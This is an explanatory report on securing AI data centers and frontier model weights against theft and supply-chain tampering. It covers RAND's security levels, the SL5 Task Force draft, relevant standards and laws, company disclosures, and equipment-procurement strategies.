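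NCC Group did that review under S.A.F.E., a program the Open Compute Project launched in 2023. A former Microsoft security chief, writing for IOActive (2023), says that Microsoft would buy and deploy a device for its Azure cloud only after a clean security report, and that this became hard to manage as the number of devices grew. To address this, S.A.F.E. has an approved company review the firmware once and lets every customer use the result. The published summary includes a hash of the reviewed version, which an operator can compare with the hash in the device's attestation report.

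A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that it shows only that someone reviewed the firmware by a common method. Buyers therefore still have to read the findings. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., which sets concrete security requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

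The Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* lists processors, network controllers, accelerators and storage as examples of device types. The examples don't include UPS units or cooling controls, which come from different manufacturers and stay in service much longer.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five attacker classes. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study and presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not a standard that a site can pass.

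| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Hardware supply | Physical access | Isolation of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust | An ordinary cloud data center | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Security review of suppliers | Guards, authorized people only | Encrypted, and kept on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sourcing with security in mind | At least two locked doors or checkpoints, regular sweeps for intruders and devices | Dedicated machines, restricted ways to use the weights |
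| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Audits of the hardware's source code | Tighter guarding, no outside devices near the weights | Separate storage, confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those states | Made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Supervision for everyone, rigorous device inspections | A network with no outside connection |

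Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the server's administrators can't read. Many of the experts agreed that it's important, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production use with model weights.

RAND calls for securing the full supply chain from SL3 upward, including equipment such as air conditioners. An operator would have trouble doing this with attestation because few building controls support it.

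The upper levels also require independent layers of defense, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. RAND's benchmark is two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer, one attempt in four would get past two layers and one in 256 would get past eight. A firmware flaw common to several layers would make success more likely, because those layers would no longer be independent.

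The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

### Progress towards the highest level

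RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND researcher Nevo, later proposed a national program to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has since done much of the practical work. It brings together AI developers, chip suppliers, data center operators and government specialists, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

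In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of its standard, which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The weights would stay in enclaves, small protected networks inside a larger network with no outside connection. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above a fixed limit must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day. At 20 seconds per step, each site would complete 4,320 steps between exchanges, whereas lockstep training combines results at every step.

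The building would follow US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and anyone servicing equipment inside would need a constant escort. Filters on the power supply would block the kind of power-line analysis that side-channel researchers have demonstrated. Racks holding the model weights would need shielding that reduces emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

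The draft is weaker on the equipment around the chips. Its specific requirements for attestation and for testing a sample before acceptance apply to AI accelerators. For other hardware, it mostly refers to NIST's general supply-chain guidance, which includes keeping an inventory of suppliers, using several of them where feasible, and inspecting critical components. An operator could follow all of these practices and still not know what firmware its optical modules run.

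Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the task force says contributors don't necessarily endorse it. The draft leaves open whether a private company can screen employees well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says it can't, and that companies will underinvest anyway because they would pay the whole cost of SL5 while much of the benefit would go to the public.

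In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* went further and concluded that one kind of SL5 site could be built with proven technology. The site is designed for inference, which means running a finished model, and uses links that physically carry data in only one direction. It also requires fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, not general use. Training would be harder to do at such a site because developers keep changing the software. The design hasn't been tested in practice, and RAND's next step would be to develop it in detail and build prototypes.

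### What IAPS wants governments to do

IAPS consulted 21 experts and made four recommendations to Western governments:

- Develop a security standard for AI data centers in phases, starting with current best practice.
- Pay for research on side channels, hardware supply chains and theft of weights, for example through the US defense research agency DARPA.
- Set up a way for AI companies and governments to exchange information about security incidents and near misses.
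- Identify which data center components come from China and move their production to more trusted countries.

The third would be the cheapest and would help with the rest, because so little is known about real attacks on AI sites. IAPS cites a significant breach in 2023 that OpenAI chose not to report to the authorities, and which it had judged to be the work of one person with no link to a foreign government. A company can't always judge this reliably by itself. The fourth would take longest, and Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to reshore the supply chain. She favored other safeguards to compensate for parts a developer can't fully trust.

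NIST has begun work on the first recommendation. Its July 2026 draft comes from the two NIST groups IAPS had suggested for the job, the computer security division and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2026) also scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework for AI data center security at a workshop that month.

### Which standards are binding?

Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own. Their draft analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, but leaves power and cooling controls, buildings, staff and the supply chain to separate work. Until that work is finished, operators have to combine standards written for other purposes.

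The main reference for firmware protection is NIST's SP 800-193, published in 2018. Its three aims are to protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect any that happen, and restore a good version. Automatic recovery could save a large site thousands of hours of manual work. The guidance covers computers, so it doesn't apply to most power-room equipment.

NIST's SP 800-234, published in 2026, adapts the agency's general catalog of security controls to high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use. It builds on a model that divides such a system into zones for access, management, computing and storage, so an operator can apply strict controls to the management zone without slowing the computing zone. The guidance fits AI systems well but not completely. Guo and Tomlinson list differences such as shared accelerators, larger scale and the gateways through which customers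 use a model.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the amount of data in an AI cluster, and that operators may hesitate to isolate suspicious machines because the lost computing time is so expensive. It also finds that existing data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions, except for classified sites.

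IEC 62443, the international standards series for industrial control systems, covers power and cooling equipment. It sets requirements for both owners and manufacturers. Owners should group equipment into zones and control the connections between them. Even basic devices should check their firmware at startup, and stricter security levels require a root of trust. A buyer could write those device requirements into a UPS contract. The series' security levels, SL1 to SL4, don't correspond to RAND's, so certification to IEC 62443's SL3 doesn't approve a controller for an AI site at RAND's SL3.

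| Standard or law | What it covers | Binding on a private AI site? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-193 | Firmware in computers | No, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST SP 800-234 | High-performance computing | No, unless a contract requires it |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial controls | No, unless a contract or local law requires it |
| NERC's security standards | Companies that run the main power grids | Not on the data center, though possibly on large generators it connects to the grid |
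| EU AI Act | The most capable general-purpose AI models | Yes, for developers that offer such models in the EU |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Data center and cloud services, among others | Yes, for companies that provide these services in the EU |

The EU AI Act requires frontier AI developers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, but it doesn't list hardware measures. NIS2 imposes duties on supply-chain security and incident reporting, but excludes data centers that companies run only for their own purposes. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. None of these laws specifically requires operators to attest their network cards or inspect their UPS units.

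ETSI, a European standards body, published more specific requirements for AI computing platforms in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, they include support for secure boot and a ban on remote access to the most powerful accounts. In the United States, a report released in August 2026 urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the main effect as access to federal services and tools. The designation would help AI companies defend themselves, but wouldn't by itself make any of these standards compulsory.

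### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, including two-person approval for some actions. In its policy at the time, the company said it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state hackers who specifically targeted it, which roughly matches RAND's SL3.

In May 2024, OpenAI published a list of protections it thought advanced AI would need. It wanted AI chips to have attestation, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorized chip. It also called for stronger physical security at data centers. The list described what the industry should develop, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's own sites had those protections.

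Google has disclosed more about hardware because it designs much of its own. Its servers contain a security chip called Titan, which checks firmware at startup and gives each machine a cryptographic identity. Google also says it vets component suppliers and uses several layers of physical security, including cameras and biometric checks. Its AI safety policy uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect future models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't describe the security of Google's current data centers.

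Amazon says its own staff have no way to log in to its Nitro servers and read customers' data, and a security company it hired in 2023 found no gaps in the design. Microsoft says Azure servers must pass attestation before handling customers' work. These commitments are useful because OpenAI and Anthropic both train models in other companies' data centers. But they mainly describe ordinary cloud servers and may not cover every part of a cluster that a developer rents as a whole.

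The companies' public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to compare them:

- the share of servers in frontier clusters that pass attestation, and how often they repeat the check
- whether anyone examines the firmware of optical modules, power supplies and UPS units
- which suppliers can reach power and cooling equipment remotely
- how many parts they inspect on delivery, and how many they have rejected for suspected tampering

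Secrecy is reasonable for floor plans, supplier names and the details of inspections. It is harder to justify for aggregate figures, because an attacker would learn little from knowing that, for example, 98 percent of a company's servers passed attestation. Outside auditors examine the large cloud companies' general security, but customers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full reports. Responsibility is also split at rented sites, where a developer that knows its own software well may know very little about the landlord's UPS units.

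### Three ways to buy equipment

An operator worried about tampered equipment can buy only from sources it trusts, inspect a sample of what arrives, or design the site so that one bad part can't do much harm.

| Strategy | Main cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted origin | Higher prices and less choice | Up to years if trusted manufacturers lack capacity | Tampering in transit, accidental flaws, bad parts from a supplier's own suppliers |
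| Inspection of samples | Skilled staff, equipment and units destroyed in testing | Days or weeks for each shipment | Rare or targeted tampering, hidden functions waiting for a trigger, later updates |
| Designs that tolerate a bad part | Spares, duplicate equipment and some computing time | Little if planned early, long if added to a finished site | Parts that have to handle secrets, flaws that several suppliers share |

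Buying from trusted sources also covers firmware updates, which inspectors at the loading dock never see. But the NSA's interceptions show that someone can tamper with an honest manufacturer's product on its way to the customer. Import bans force everyone to adopt this strategy at once, which worsens the shortage of trusted suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say organizations should start planning supply-chain verification years before they need SL4 or SL5 protection.

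As with the inverters, inspecting a sample can easily miss tampering that affects only a few units. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 optical modules delivered to a site are bad, and that inspectors can always recognize one. If they examine a random 1,000, the chance that they miss all 20 is:

(1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.82

Inspectors would need to examine about 13,900 modules for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. At half an hour each, that is nearly 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of work for one person. If only one module is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of including it. Inspectors can improve these odds by concentrating on shipments that arrived late, changed route or came in damaged packaging.

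The third strategy works even if nobody finds the bad part. Encrypting data before it enters an optical module makes a spying module nearly useless, and repeating calculations on other machines can expose a faulty machine. Spares help when parts wear out, are sabotaged or become unavailable because of an export ban. If a site with 100,000 AI chips uses 500,000 modules and keeps 5 percent extra at an assumed $600 each, the spares cost $15 million. A shortage that left the chips idle for 30 days would cost $216 million.

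Using two suppliers is the most common form of this strategy, and its effect depends on the arrangement. Suppose each supplier independently has a 2 percent chance of being compromised. If each provides half of a site's switches, the chance that an attacker can shut down all of them falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. But the chance that the attacker controls at least some switches, which may be enough to spy, rises to almost 4 percent. If two encryption devices from different suppliers are placed one after the other, the attacker has to defeat both to read the data. Thiergart and colleagues require that arrangement for links between SL5 facilities.

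Brand names don't reliably show whether two suppliers are independent. A buyer who had split an order among Asus, HPE and Lenovo could still have had the MegaRAC flaw in every machine, so buyers need to ask in the purchasing contract who wrote the firmware as well as who assembled the machine.

It is sensible to tolerate bad parts wherever the design allows and save the expensive checks for the rest. Optical modules can carry encrypted data, and a site can have spare transformers and a way to bypass a failed UPS. But the AI chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters the chip during manufacturing could bypass all the other security mechanisms. For the chip, an operator has to rely on a trusted manufacturer and careful testing of samples, though both can fail.
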